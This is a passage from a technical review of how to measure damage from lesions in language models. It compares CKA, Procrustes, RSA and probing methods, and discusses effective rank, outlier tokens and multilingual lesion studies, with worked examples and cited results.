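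Now give the tokens a third coordinate that the lesion leaves alone, with the values 7.07, 7.07, −7.07 and −7.07. Its squares add up to 200, which joins the diagonal of all three matrices:

CKA = (2² + 200²) / (√(2² + 2² + 200²) · √(2² + 200²)) = 0.99995

The lesion has destroyed the same feature as before. The last two tokens differed only in that feature and now have identical states, yet the score is almost perfect.

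Finally, rotating the original four points by 90 degrees moves (1, 0) to (0, 1) and (0, 1) to (−1, 0). CKA between the original and rotated points is exactly 1. But if a unit in the next layer takes the first coordinate as input, it receives 1, −1, 0 and 0 in the intact model and 0, 0, −1 and 1 after the rotation, so its input is wrong for every token.

| Measure | Changes it ignores | Second coordinate erased | Same lesion, with large third coordinate | Rotation by 90° |
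|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative Euclidean distance | none | 0.707 | 0.099 | 1.414 |
| Mean cosine similarity | length of each state | undefined | 0.995 | 0 |
| RSA (Euclidean distances, Pearson correlation) | rotation, shift, uniform rescaling | 0 | 0.996 | 1 |
| Mean canonical correlation | any invertible linear map, shift | 0.5 | 0.667 | 1 |
| Procrustes distance, not normalised | rotation | 1.414 | 1.414 | 0 |
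| Linear CKA | rotation, shift, uniform rescaling | 0.707 | 0.99995 | 1 |

Identical states score 0 on the two distances and 1 on the other four measures. The mean cosine is undefined in the first case because two of the lesioned states have no direction. The erased direction counts as 0 in the canonical correlations. The Procrustes distance is the same with and without the third coordinate only because it is not divided by the overall size of the states. With the usual normalisation, adding the third coordinate would reduce it from 0.765 to 0.099.

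A short formula explains the CKA column. Write λ for the variance of the states along each of their principal components, which are the perpendicular directions that account for the most variance, then the next most, and so on. If a lesion deletes some components and leaves the rest alone, then

CKA = √(sum of λ² over the surviving components / sum of λ² over all components),

whereas the relative distance, for centred states, is

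√(sum of λ over the deleted components / sum of λ over all components).

CKA weights each component by the square of its variance, so a component with 100 times the variance of another gets 10,000 times the weight. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) derives a similar result for perturbing a component rather than deleting it. In that case, CKA depends on the square of the component's variance, and a score closely related to Procrustes distance depends on the variance itself.

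A CKA close to 1 is also weaker evidence of similarity than it seems. *AttnDiff* (2026), which uses CKA to detect copied models, proves that if the centred table of dot products changes by a relative amount ε, then 1 − CKA is at most 2ε². A lesion that changes the table by 10 per cent therefore cannot lower CKA below 0.98.

### Large coordinates and large tokens in real models

In trained language models, a few coordinates often have far more variance than the others, like the third coordinate in the example. Some tokens also have very large states. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) compares the layers of 16 language models. In Llama-3.1-8B, a larger model, the state at the first position reached 310 times the usual length at layer 2. In Gemma-3-12b, the peak was 11 times the usual length, at layer 7.

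One such token can determine the CKA score. In a 500-token text, suppose the first state is 310 times as long as each of the others and at right angles to them. If the lesion doesn't change that first state, CKA stays above 0.9999 however much the other 499 change. Query and key lesions never change it. If a lesion to an early feed-forward block shrinks the first state to normal size, CKA can fall close to zero even when the other 499 barely change.

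### Do the scores track what a network can do?

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, ran the test closest to the worked example. They deleted principal components, starting with the smallest, from the hidden states of BERT base, an older language model with 12 layers of 768 coordinates. After each deletion they trained a probe to predict from the remaining components whether a film review was positive. They counted a change as detectable by a measure once its distance on that measure exceeded the distance between two BERT models trained from different random starting weights.

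At the last layer, CKA passed this threshold only after they had deleted 97 per cent of the components, by which point the probe's accuracy had fallen from 80 to 63 per cent (guessing gives 50). Procrustes distance passed it after about 85 per cent had been deleted, when the probe's accuracy was 70 per cent. PWCCA passed it after about 55 per cent, when accuracy was 75 per cent.

PWCCA also reacts strongly to differences that hardly matter. It gave a larger distance between layer 7 of two BERT models with different starting weights than between layer 7 and any other layer of the same model. Ding and colleagues then checked more systematically whether each score rises with the loss of probe accuracy. Over many deletions and ten models, the rank correlation was 0.87 for PWCCA, 0.86 for Procrustes and 0.75 for CKA. All three were poor predictors of how separately trained models would differ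 on unusual test sentences. For sentences that test reasoning about numbers, no correlation exceeded 0.13.

Their threshold is too high for lesion studies. Two separately trained models differ a lot even when both are undamaged, whereas an intact model and an unlesioned copy of it differ only by rounding error. A lesion could therefore do real damage and still produce a much smaller difference than the one between two training runs.

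Deleting the largest component first produces the opposite error. *Geometric Stability* (2026) tested this on artificial data whose components have sizes 100, 50, 33 and so on. Removing the first component lowered CKA to 0.273 and the Procrustes score to 0.389, and after five deletions CKA was 0.043. CKA can therefore stay high when nearly all the components are removed or fall sharply when only one is, depending on their size.

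CKA has done better in broader comparisons. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) ran six tests of 24 measures on models that included SmolLM2-1.7B. CKA ranked first overall for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. In the detailed results for BERT on film reviews, however, CKA had a correlation of 0.48 with how much two models' predictions differed and −0.06 with the difference in their accuracy. Preprocessing also made a large difference. Two versions of Procrustes distance that differ only in whether they normalise the overall size scored 0.49 and 0.86 at distinguishing models trained on correct labels from models trained on scrambled ones.

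This ranking doesn't carry over directly to lesions. The models in these tests were separately trained or fine-tuned, which makes ignoring rotations an advantage, and none of the 24 measures is a plain distance between matching coordinates. In *Does Representation Similarity Capture Function Similarity?*, Hayne, Jung and Carter (2024) judged similarity measures by ablation (removing parts of a network). They recommend that interpretability researchers rely on measures tested this way. An equivalent test on small language models, with known lesions and known losses of function, would be more useful here than another ranking of separately trained models.

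### How easily CKA moves without a change in function

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, looked at the reverse problem, a low score for states that still work. They proved what happens when a fraction ρ of the points stays put and all the others move a distance c in the same direction. As c grows, CKA approaches

ρ/(1 − ρ) · ‖m‖² / E‖x‖² · √D.

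Here m is the mean of the points that stayed, E‖x‖² is the average squared length of all points, and D = (Σλ)² / Σλ² estimates how many dimensions they spread across. After centring, moving one point has the same effect as moving all the others the opposite way, so the formula also covers a single outlier. For one point of average length among 10,000, with D = 100, the limit is about 0.001.

They confirmed the effect in an image classifier. They took its states for 10,000 images and moved those of one group in a direction that did not cross the boundaries between classes. CKA fell towards 0, although the same linear classifier still got more than 90 per cent of the images right. They also retrained a network to produce chosen CKA values between its layers while keeping its outputs. Accuracy fell from 85.9 per cent to 85.5 when they made all the layers look as similar as possible, and to 85.4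 when they made them look as different as possible.

Lesion studies don't retrain models to manipulate CKA scores, and Davari and colleagues acknowledge that some of these changes may not occur in many applications. Moving a group of points is a greater concern because a lesion can easily cause it. For example, if a head normally adds a fixed vector to all punctuation marks, removing the head shifts those tokens together. CKA may then fall sharply even if every later layer can still distinguish the punctuation marks from other tokens and from one another.

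Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues found in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) that a high score can be just as misleading, for other measures as well as CKA. They used an extra training objective to change how the neurons of a small digit-recognition network were organised. RSA, CKA and a Procrustes score did not change significantly, even though networks trained with and without this objective differed in which parts of the input drove their outputs.

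### Similar states and similar predictions

In *Comparing Representational and Functional Similarity in Small Transformer Language Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on an artificial language with nested structure. They varied the models' size and starting weights, tracked them through training, and tested their generalisation in several ways. Models with similar hidden states did not always make similar predictions, and the result depended on which hidden states were compared.

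In *Unraveling Syntax*, Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2026) later found a related mismatch between internal states and performance in small transformers trained on artificial grammars. Training first on part of a grammar consistently produced internal states that better reflected the grammar's structure, but improved final performance only in models that were tiny relative to the grammar.

The intact and lesioned models normally use the same matrix to turn the last hidden state into scores for the next token. If their outputs differ for a token, their last hidden states must differ too, and a direct distance between those states will be above zero. This inference doesn't hold for separately trained models, because their matrices can differ. CKA can still be 1 when the outputs differ, because rotating or shifting the states doesn't change it. A difference between hidden states on any of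 these measures doesn't imply that the outputs differ, because later computation can ignore some differences.

### Reducing the errors

One remedy for oversized coordinates is to drop them. *How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) corrupts the input text of GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 rather than their weights, but its CKA procedure also works for lesions. The procedure ranks the coordinates by variance on clean text, removes the top five from both tables, and then computes CKA. In the worked example, dropping the top coordinate brings the score back down from 0.99995 to 0.707.

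They also cut every text to 128 tokens so that the tables would match in size. But a typo can change how the tokenizer splits a word, so the 40th token may still belong to different words in the two runs. Lesion studies avoid this problem by feeding the intact and lesioned models identical tokens.

Dropping the five largest coordinates has risks. The number is arbitrary, and a coordinate that is small in the intact model but huge after the lesion is kept. A large direction spread across many coordinates also remains, although removing the top principal component instead would eliminate it. The large coordinates may also be important to the model, in which case dropping them hides any damage to them. Reporting the score with and without them avoids having to choose whether to drop them. Another option is to divide each coordinate by its standard deviation in the intact model, which gives all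 of them equal weight but amplifies those that are mostly noise.

Using too few tokens causes a different error, an inflated CKA score. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) show in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* that ordinary CKA can be high even for unrelated random numbers. When both tables have d columns and n rows, one per token, an approximation they quote gives a score of d / (d + n + 1). For 2,048 coordinates, this is 0.80 with 500 tokens and 0.17 with 10,000. The inflation is smaller for real hidden states because they vary in fewer dimensions than random numbers do, but a lesion that destroyed all correspondence between the models could still get a fairly high score.

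The cause is the diagonal of each table of dot products. It holds every token's similarity to itself, which is positive in any model. The debiased estimator, which *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) also uses in a version for small batches, sets the diagonals of K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ to zero, giving K̃ and L̃, and computes

h(K, L) = [tr(K̃L̃) + (1ᵀK̃1)(1ᵀL̃1) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2 · 1ᵀK̃L̃1 / (n − 2)] / (n(n − 3)),

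where 1 is a column of ones, so that 1ᵀK̃1 is the sum of all entries. Debiased CKA is h(K, L) / √(h(K, K) h(L, L)). It is close to 0 for unrelated states and can be slightly negative.

Debiasing is especially important for lesions that add noise. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026), adding random noise to averaged language-model states raised ordinary CKA but not the debiased score. A researcher using ordinary CKA could conclude that a noisier lesion did less damage. But debiasing doesn't help with oversized components. When *Geometric Stability* removed the largest component, the debiased score was 0.262 and the ordinary score was 0.273.

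More data helps both versions. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) compared image models and found that most forms of CKA stabilised with 10,000 images, while one that focuses on near neighbours needed 30,000. Ten thousand tokens are probably not equivalent to 10,000 images, because neighbouring tokens share a topic and much of their context. Drawing the tokens from many texts is safer than drawing them from a few long ones.

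Davari and colleagues recommend using several measures together. For lesions, a sensible minimum is the relative distance, the cosine, Procrustes distance and debiased CKA with and without the largest coordinates, since each detects some changes that the others miss. If the direct distance is large and the Procrustes distance is small, the lesion has mostly rotated the states. If both are large and CKA is near 1, the lesion may have shifted all tokens, rescaled the states uniformly or changed low-variance directions. Comparing the column means would reveal a shift. Researchers use effective rank to measure how many dimensions the states still fill, which none of these scores measures.

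Interpreting a score also requires a noise floor, the range of values that matched random lesions produce. A CKA of 0.97 after a targeted lesion is unremarkable if 20 random lesions of the same size and depth give values between 0.95 and 0.98, but it indicates an unusually large change if they all give more than 0.999. The noise floor also makes scores easier to interpret across layers and models, whose normal ranges differ. It doesn't help if the measure can't detect the change in question. For example, if the first token's hidden state is so large that it dominates CKA, and none of the lesions alters it, the targeted and random lesions will all score close to 1.

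### Which tokens, and whether to average them

A researcher can use every token's state as a separate row, keep only the last token's state from each text, or average all of a text's states into one row. This choice can affect the result as much as the choice of distance measure. Only the last token's state can depend on the whole text, but using it alone misses damage at earlier tokens and gives just one row per text.

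Averaged hidden states and CKA are a poor combination for measuring lesion damage, because together they can hide both changes to single tokens and shifts common to all tokens. If a lesion shifts the hidden state of one token in a hundred, the average shifts by only a hundredth of that amount. If it shifts half the tokens one way and half the other, the average may not move at all. A shift common to all tokens survives averaging, but CKA's centring then removes it.

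The giant first token also affects states averaged over a text. A state with 310 times the typical norm adds a vector with 2.4 times the typical norm to the average of a 128-token text, and 1.2 times the typical norm to that of a 256-token text. If every text begins with the same start marker, this contribution is the same for all texts of equal length, and centring removes it. When text lengths vary, the averaged states may differ mainly because of text length.

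Gahtan and colleagues show that the way hidden states are processed before they are compared can reverse the result. They averaged the states of 10,000 passages, computed CKA between the layers of each model, and condensed the values into a single number, which they compared with the value expected if every layer added something unrelated to what the others added. Gemma-3-12b was the only model whose layers appeared less alike than this reference, by about 17 per cent. Leaving out the first position, scaling each token's state to the same length before averaging, or removing the largest principal components each made the layers appear more alike than the reference, by 27 to 42 per cent. For Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out the first position raised the similarity from 24 to 41 per cent above the reference. A lesion study should at least leave out the first token or report it separately.

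The mix of texts has a similar effect. *Dogs aren't Cars* (2026) reports that when a set of images spans many categories, the broad differences between categories dominate CKA, and that disagreements between models appear when all the images show dogs. The same is probably true of text. If half the tokens come from English prose and half from computer code, a lesioned model that still separates the two will score well even if it no longer distinguishes singular from plural. Comparing states on sentences that differ only in number, such as "The key is" and "The keys are", would be a better way to detect that loss.

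## Do lesioned representations lose dimensions or structure?

A lesion can reduce the number of dimensions that the hidden states fill, or it can mix up groups of hidden states, such as those for tokens of different languages. Either can happen without the other. For example, if a lesion erased everything except the direction that separates English tokens from Chinese ones, the hidden states would fill only one dimension, but the two groups would be more distinct than before. Researchers use effective rank and related counts to detect the loss of dimensions, and cluster measures to detect the mixing of groups.

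### Counting dimensions

The singular values σ₁, σ₂, … of a table of hidden states measure how far the states extend along a set of perpendicular directions. Haggi-Mani and Rish (2026), in *Relevant and Irrelevant*, divide each singular value by the total to get its share, pᵢ = σᵢ / Σσⱼ, and define effective rank as the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

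Singular values of 1, 1, 1 and 1 have equal shares and give an effective rank of 4. Values of 4, 1, 1 and 1 have shares of 4/7, 1/7, 1/7 and 1/7. Their entropy is 1.154, so the effective rank is 3.17. A fall in effective rank means the states have become less evenly spread over the available directions.

Some researchers apply the same formula to the squared singular values. The participation ratio, which also uses squares, is (Σλ)² / Σλ², where λ is the variance along each principal component. Davari and colleagues used this estimate of dimension in their formula for CKA. A fall in the participation ratio has the same meaning, but this measure is more sensitive to the largest direction.

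| Singular values | Change from four equal directions | Effective rank | Effective rank from squares | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | none | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4, 1, 1, 1 | one grew fourfold | 3.17 | 1.84 | 1.39 |
| 1, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | three shrank to a quarter | 3.17 | 1.84 | 1.39 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0.04 | one almost vanished | 3.17 | 3.01 | 3.00 |

An effective rank of 3.17 can mean that one of four directions has nearly vanished, or that all four are intact and one has grown. The singular values distinguish these cases, so a lesion study should report them along with the effective rank.

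These measures count straight directions. A curved thread winding through three-dimensional space can have an effective rank near 3, although one number, the distance along the thread, is enough to locate any point on it. Its intrinsic dimension is 1. One common way to estimate intrinsic dimension is TwoNN, a method that *Choosing the Number of Attention Heads from Intrinsic Dimension* (2026) credits to Facco and colleagues. For each of n points, it takes the distances r₁ and r₂ to the nearest and second-nearest neighbours and computes

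d = n / Σ log(r₂ / r₁)

In a space with many dimensions, the second neighbour is hardly farther away than the first, so the ratio of their distances is close to 1 and the estimated dimension is high. If the logarithm of this ratio averages 0.1, the estimate is 10. A fall in the estimate means that states differ from their closest neighbours in fewer independent ways. With enough points, stretching one direction fourfold barely changes the estimate, so it is a useful check on effective rank. *Bridging Information-Theoretic and Geometric Compression in Language Models* (2023) uses the last token of each text as one point, so a reliable estimate needs many texts.

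The silhouette coefficient measures how well labelled groups separate. For each token, a is its average distance to the other tokens in its group, and b is its average distance to the tokens of the nearest other group. The token's score is (b − a) / max(a, b), and the coefficient is the average score over all tokens. It is near 1 for tight, well-separated groups and near 0 for overlapping ones. A fall means the groups have moved closer together or the scatter within them has grown. Shrinking all the representations uniformly doesn't change the coefficient.

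A low number of dimensions alone doesn't indicate damage. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) estimates intrinsic dimensions of only about 5 to 38 for hidden states with 768 to 4,096 coordinates. In Llama models, lower values at the last layer went with better performance. Haggi-Mani and Rish trained small networks with 64 coordinates on artificial sequences in which each token soon becomes irrelevant to later ones. The data had so little structure to represent that a network without attention settled at an effective rank of about 1.8, and adding attention did not reduce its error.

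### When one token outweighs the rest

In real models, the direction that grows often belongs to a single token. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved a bound on how much the first token contributes:

σ₁² ≥ M + αR

Here M is the squared length of the first token's state, R is the sum of the squared lengths of the other tokens' states, and α, between 0 and 1, measures how closely those states line up with the first. If M is much larger than R, one direction dominates no matter how varied the other states are.

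Gahtan and colleagues found that the first token's hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B is 310 times the usual length. If the other 499 states in a 500-token text all had the usual length and were at right angles to it and to one another, they would be as varied as possible, with an effective rank of 499. Including the first token would lower the effective rank to about 90 when computed from singular values and to 1.07 when computed from squared singular values. Two researchers could therefore report very different dimensions for the same hidden states by using different versions of the formula.

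*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that the enlarged first token has much the same state in every text, so pooling many texts doesn't solve the problem. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that Gemma 7B reaches the same imbalance by starting with large states for all tokens and then shrinking every one except the first.

A lesion can therefore raise the number of dimensions. In Pythia-410M, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed what the feed-forward blocks add to the first token in layer 0 and layers 5 to 7, where the token's state grows. Removing it at one of these stages undid part of the mid-network fall in dimension, and removing it at all of them undid the whole fall. In the larger Llama 3 8B, removing it at the first layer alone was enough. Damaging an early feed-forward block may therefore increase the measured number of dimensions if the count includes the first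 token.

### A lesion study in three languages

The fullest report of lost structure comes from models much larger than the small models covered here. In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) lesioned six models of 7 to 14 billion parameters from the Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families to find out whether the weights that make a model useful for predicting brain activity are the same for different languages.

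They trained each model further on novels in English, Chinese and French, separately for each language, and scored each weight θ by gradient times weight:

I(θ) = |θ| · Σₜ |∂Loss/∂θ at step t|

A weight scores highly if it is large and the loss was sensitive to it during this training. To find the "core", they added each weight's scores for the three languages and zeroed the top 1 per cent. They did this separately for each component in each layer, which spread the damage through the network. For the language-specific lesions, they compared a weight's percentile in one language with the higher of its percentiles in the other two, and zeroed the 1 per cent with the largest advantage.

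In Qwen2.5-7B, the core lesion raised perplexity from 6.75 to 3,792,672.75. The silhouette coefficient of the final hidden states, with the three languages as groups, fell from 0.4277 to 0.0594.

Cui and colleagues also averaged the final hidden states over each sentence and trained small classifiers on the averages. The four probing tasks were to identify the sentence's length, the depth of its syntax tree, its top-level phrases, and whether two coordinated clauses had been swapped. Accuracy fell on every task in every language, and most on the last two.

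The brain comparison used scans of 112 people who had listened to about 100 minutes of *The Little Prince* in their native language. A linear regression predicted the activity at each point in the brain from the model's final hidden states. The core lesion reduced the correlation between predicted and measured activity by 60.32 per cent on average.

The language-specific lesions did much less damage. In Qwen2.5-7B, the tokens of the three languages still formed separate clusters. In Mistral-8B, each lesion reduced the correlation most for native speakers of the language it targeted. The English lesion also affected French speakers more than Chinese speakers, and the French lesion affected English speakers more than Chinese speakers.

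### Is the collapse about language?

Cui and colleagues interpret the core lesion as removing computations central to representing language. This is hard to establish because the lesioned model's perplexity is about 25 times what uniform guessing among Qwen2.5's roughly 152,000 tokens would give. Almost any property would probably be harder to read from the hidden states of a model this badly damaged. The probing results are also consistent with general damage, since accuracy fell for sentence length too, which isn't a syntactic property.

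The silhouette coefficient measures how well the model's states separate English, Chinese and French, which is narrower than linguistic structure. A model could separate them from vocabulary alone, because Chinese and French texts share few tokens. The fall in the coefficient also does not prove that the languages moved closer together. The two scores imply that the average distance within a language rose from roughly 57 to 94 per cent of the distance to the nearest other language. In a space with many dimensions, this would happen if the gaps between the languages stayed the same and the scatter within each grew fourfold. If the extra scatter lay in unrelated directions, a linear classifier could still tell the languages apart.

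The random control addresses only part of the objection. Cui and colleagues report it for brain prediction but not for the silhouette, the probes or perplexity. It can show that the choice of weights mattered, but it can't separate the loss of something linguistic from general breakdown. Random lesions of this size usually leave a model working, so the control compares a broken model with a working one. For example, in *Unveiling Linguistic Regions in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) used nearly the same score to choose which 3 per cent of the weights in LLaMA-2-7B to lesion. Perplexity on Arabic text was 6.8 in the intact model, 7.9 after a random lesion and 127,208 after the targeted one.

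Changing a single parameter can cause general breakdown. When Zhang and colleagues reset the first-layer scaling factor for coordinate 2100 in LLaMA-2-13B to its initial value, perplexity rose from 5.9 to 83,224. Coordinate 2100 is one of two outliers in that model. When they removed the three highest-scoring coordinates from the attention and feed-forward matrices, perplexity reached 37,344, but it reached only 78 when they spared the outliers. Once the lesion covered ten coordinates, the model collapsed even with the outliers spared, so the outliers are only part of the explanation. Cui and colleagues' core may also include such coordinates, since gradient times weight is high for large weights to which the loss is sensitive.

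The strongest evidence that lesions don't erase linguistic knowledge comes from retraining. Zhang and colleagues zeroed the top 1 per cent of weights in LLaMA-2-7B, which raised perplexity on English text to 4.2 million. They then trained the damaged model on 2,000 samples of Chinese text, allowing the zeroed weights to change. English perplexity fell to 14.4, close to its original level. Since 2,000 Chinese samples can't teach a model English, most of the model's knowledge of English must have survived in the other weights.

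When the team held the zeroed weights at zero and trained the model on Chinese, Chinese recovered, but English perplexity was still 5,302 even after 200,000 samples. They conclude that the region encodes competence in many languages. The fast recovery suggests instead that the rest of the network needs these weights to use what it has stored.

A much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, also recovered in *Post-Training Probability Manifold Correction via Structured SVD Pruning and Self-Referential Distillation* (2026). Pruning raised its perplexity to 682, and further training then brought it below that of the unpruned model.

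Which weights count as "core" also depends on the selection rule. *Unveiling A Core Linguistic Region in Large Language Models* (2023) selected the weights that changed least during further training on six languages. Perturbing 1 per cent of the model's weights, chosen this way, raised perplexity to nearly 100,000. If different rules can each yield a small set of weights that breaks the model when perturbed, the damage is weak evidence that language resides in any particular set.

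Cui and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest either varying the percentage of weights removed or comparing lesions that raise perplexity equally but remove different weights. The second approach would be more decisive, because if a random lesion large enough to raise perplexity as much as the core lesion does left the languages well separated, the collapse would be specific to the core.

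The language-specific lesions are better evidence for now, because the models still work. Zhang and colleagues found similar selectivity in LLaMA-2-7B. Removing the weights specific to Russian raised perplexity from 12.1 to 41.4 on Russian and from 9.4 to 22.6 on Ukrainian, but only from 8.6 to 8.9 on Chinese.

### What a UMAP plot can show

Cui and colleagues illustrate the effects of both kinds of lesion with UMAP, which links each point in a high-dimensional space to its nearest neighbours and then arranges the points in two dimensions so that linked points stay close. If the tokens of each language form a separate cluster on the map, most of them probably also have neighbours from the same language in the original space. The clusters that remain after language-specific lesions are therefore evidence that the representations still group tokens by language.

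The sizes of the islands and the distances between them are much less reliable, because the method preserves neighbourhoods but distorts longer distances. Cui and colleagues also fitted separate maps for the intact and lesioned models, so the maps don't share axes. Drawing them together can't show that a language's tokens have shifted or that the whole cloud has become compressed. To show movement, they would have to fit one map and place both models' states on it.

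Before running UMAP, Cui and colleagues reduced the states to their 50 largest principal components. If a lesion inflates directions unrelated to language, those directions can fill the 50 components and displace the ones that separate the languages. The map would then show overlap that isn't there in the full states. The silhouette coefficient avoids this problem because they computed it in the original space.

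### Measurements in models under 3 billion parameters

Few direct measurements exist for small models. Apart from the Pythia-410M experiment, the main measurement is from Roll and colleagues, who found that feed-forward lesions reduced rank more than attention lesions.

*How Language Models Compress and Compare* (Eliasof, 2026) reports that effective rank fell in the middle layers and rose again towards the end in 14 intact models, including several Pythia models from 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. A lesioned model's rank at one layer is therefore comparable only with the intact model's rank at the same layer. Where rank was lowest in Pythia-2.8B and the larger Qwen2.5-7B, attention raised it and the feed-forward block lowered it. Removing the feed-forward block there should raise the rank at first, but Roll and colleagues found the opposite. The depth of the lesion or the response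 of later layers might explain the difference.

Eliasof also removed dimensions directly. Near the lowest point, he kept only the leading quarter of the directions in each prompt's hidden states. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by 7.17 percentage points, averaged over the same two models. His random controls changed the hidden states by the same total amount as the targeted intervention. However, repeating one of the wrong answers in a prompt could reduce accuracy sharply with little change in the geometric scores.

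Pruning without retraining is also a lesion, and it has no consistent effect on geometry. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) pruned three models of 1 to 2 billion parameters and trained sparse autoencoders, which rebuild each hidden state from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. They didn't measure rank, but the share of variance that an autoencoder fails to rebuild is a rough guide to how complicated the states are.

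| Model and pruning | Perplexity | Variance not rebuilt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, intact | 64.2 | 0.367 |
| Gemma 3 1B, 60% of weights removed | 110,751 | 0.241 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, intact | 17.7 | 0.356 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 50% of weights removed | 2,583 | 0.487 |

Heavy pruning made Gemma's states simpler and Llama's more complicated, although it ruined both models' predictions. The difference may come partly from how the team chose which weights to remove. They removed the smallest weights from Llama, but for Gemma they used Wanda, a method that selects weights by both their size and how strongly their inputs are active.

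Hidden states can also look well preserved in a model that no longer works. Borobia and colleagues applied an existing autoencoder, trained on the intact Gemma 3 1B, to a version of the model with half its weights removed by Wanda. The fraction of variance the autoencoder failed to reconstruct rose only from 0.011 to 0.024, while perplexity rose from 64.2 to 34,020. A few very large coordinates may account for much of this apparent stability. The team's own autoencoders, which first put all coordinates on the same scale, failed to reconstruct 0.367 of the variance even in the intact model.

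They also counted how many dictionary entries from the intact model had a close match in the pruned one. At 30 per cent sparsity with Wanda, Gemma 3 1B kept 67 per cent of them, and rarely used entries survived far more often than common ones. These rates are hard to interpret because two autoencoders trained on the same model from different random starting values shared fewer than 4 per cent of their entries. The match between the intact and pruned models is probably much higher largely because their autoencoders began training from the same values. If so, rare entries would match best because training had changed them least.

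## Is linguistic information lost, or does the model stop using it?

Suppose a lesioned model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "is". Its hidden states may no longer encode that the subject is plural, or they may still encode it in a form that the later layers can't use. Distances and dimension counts can't distinguish these cases, because neither is tied to a particular linguistic property. A probe tests for a specific property, but what its accuracy means depends on how the researcher trained the probe and what they compare the accuracy with.

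### Training and checking a probe

The usual probe is a logistic regression. For a hidden state h, it gives each label c the score w_c · h + b_c, and a softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts the probe's weights to make the correct labels as probable as possible, normally with a penalty on large weights, and leaves the language model unchanged. The researcher then measures accuracy on held-out text. Neighbouring tokens share much of their context, so splitting the data by whole texts is safer than splitting it by tokens. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) does this by dividing the sequences before cutting them into positions.

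In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a probe on BERT to label the names of people, places and organisations. The probe was right for 93.5 per cent of tokens, while the simplest baseline, always choosing the most common label, would have been right for 86.1 per cent.

Word identity is a stronger baseline, since a probe can label "the" correctly without any context. In *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, Hernandez and Andreas (2021) trained probes to choose among 45 part-of-speech tags. The probes' accuracy was 81 per cent on BERT's word embeddings, which contain no context, and 88 per cent at layer 8. A lesion that destroyed everything context contributes might therefore lower such a probe's accuracy by only about 7 points, so the change of under 2 per cent that Roll and colleagues report for coarse probes is hard to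 interpret. A probe would be more sensitive if it tested a property that the word itself doesn't reveal, such as whether the subject is singular or plural, read at "cabinet" in "the keys to the cabinet".

Control labels show how much a probe can achieve by memorising words. The researcher gives each word in the vocabulary the same arbitrary tag wherever it occurs, then trains the same kind of probe on these tags, a method that Elazar and colleagues credit to Hewitt and Liang. At BERT's first layer, Hernandez and Andreas got 84 per cent on the real tags and 80 per cent on the arbitrary ones, so the high score is weak evidence that the probe found grammatical information. At layer 12, the figures were 85 and 68 per cent, and the probe needed only 10 dimensions of the hidden state for the real tags but 256 for the arbitrary ones.

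More flexible probes memorise more. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that linear probes of modern language models had a larger accuracy gap between real and control labels than nonlinear probes did, although the nonlinear probes could extract more about word identity. A linear probe is therefore a sensible default, with a small nonlinear probe as a check when the linear one fails.

### Frozen and refitted probes

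If the researcher standardised the intact states before training, the frozen probe must keep those means and standard deviations as well as its weights. The refitted probe should use the same texts, labels and split as the original. Together the two probes have four possible outcomes:

| Frozen probe | Refitted probe | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| works | works | The property is still readable in its original form |
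| fails | works | The property is still readable, but its form has changed |
| fails | fails | No linear probe of this kind can read the property at this site |
| works | fails | Something went wrong in the refitting |

A lesion can make a frozen probe fail but leave a refitted probe accurate simply by shifting every token's value by the same amount. Suppose singular nouns have the value 2 along some direction, plural nouns have the value 4, and the frozen probe classifies values above 3 as plural. If a lesion removes a block that added 2 to every token, the values become 0 and 2, and the frozen probe classifies every noun as singular. Refitting the probe moves the threshold to 1 and eliminates the errors.

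The model's later layers can't refit to the lesioned state, so if a frozen probe fails, they may misread that state too. The probe's failure doesn't prove this, because the later layers may read the property along a different direction from the probe.

When both probes fail, the information may still exist in a nonlinear form or at another token. When only the frozen probe works, this suggests a fitting problem, because refitting could have arrived at the same weights. The optimiser may have stopped early, there may be too little data, or the penalty may be too strong. Jiang found that a badly chosen penalty cut accuracy at one layer from 97.8 to 41.8 per cent without any change to the states. Lesions can cause this problem by shrinking the states. If the states shrink to a quarter of their size, the probe needs weights four times as large, and a penalty on squared weights becomes 16 times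 as large. Standardising the lesioned states before refitting removes this effect.

### Why a refitted probe often survives

Let r be the residual stream just before a feed-forward block. The intact block adds its output F(r), so the layer's final state is r + F(r). If a lesion zeroes the block's output, the final state is r. A probe refitted there trains on the same vectors as a probe placed just before the block in the intact model, so it can read everything that was readable before the block, with the same accuracy.

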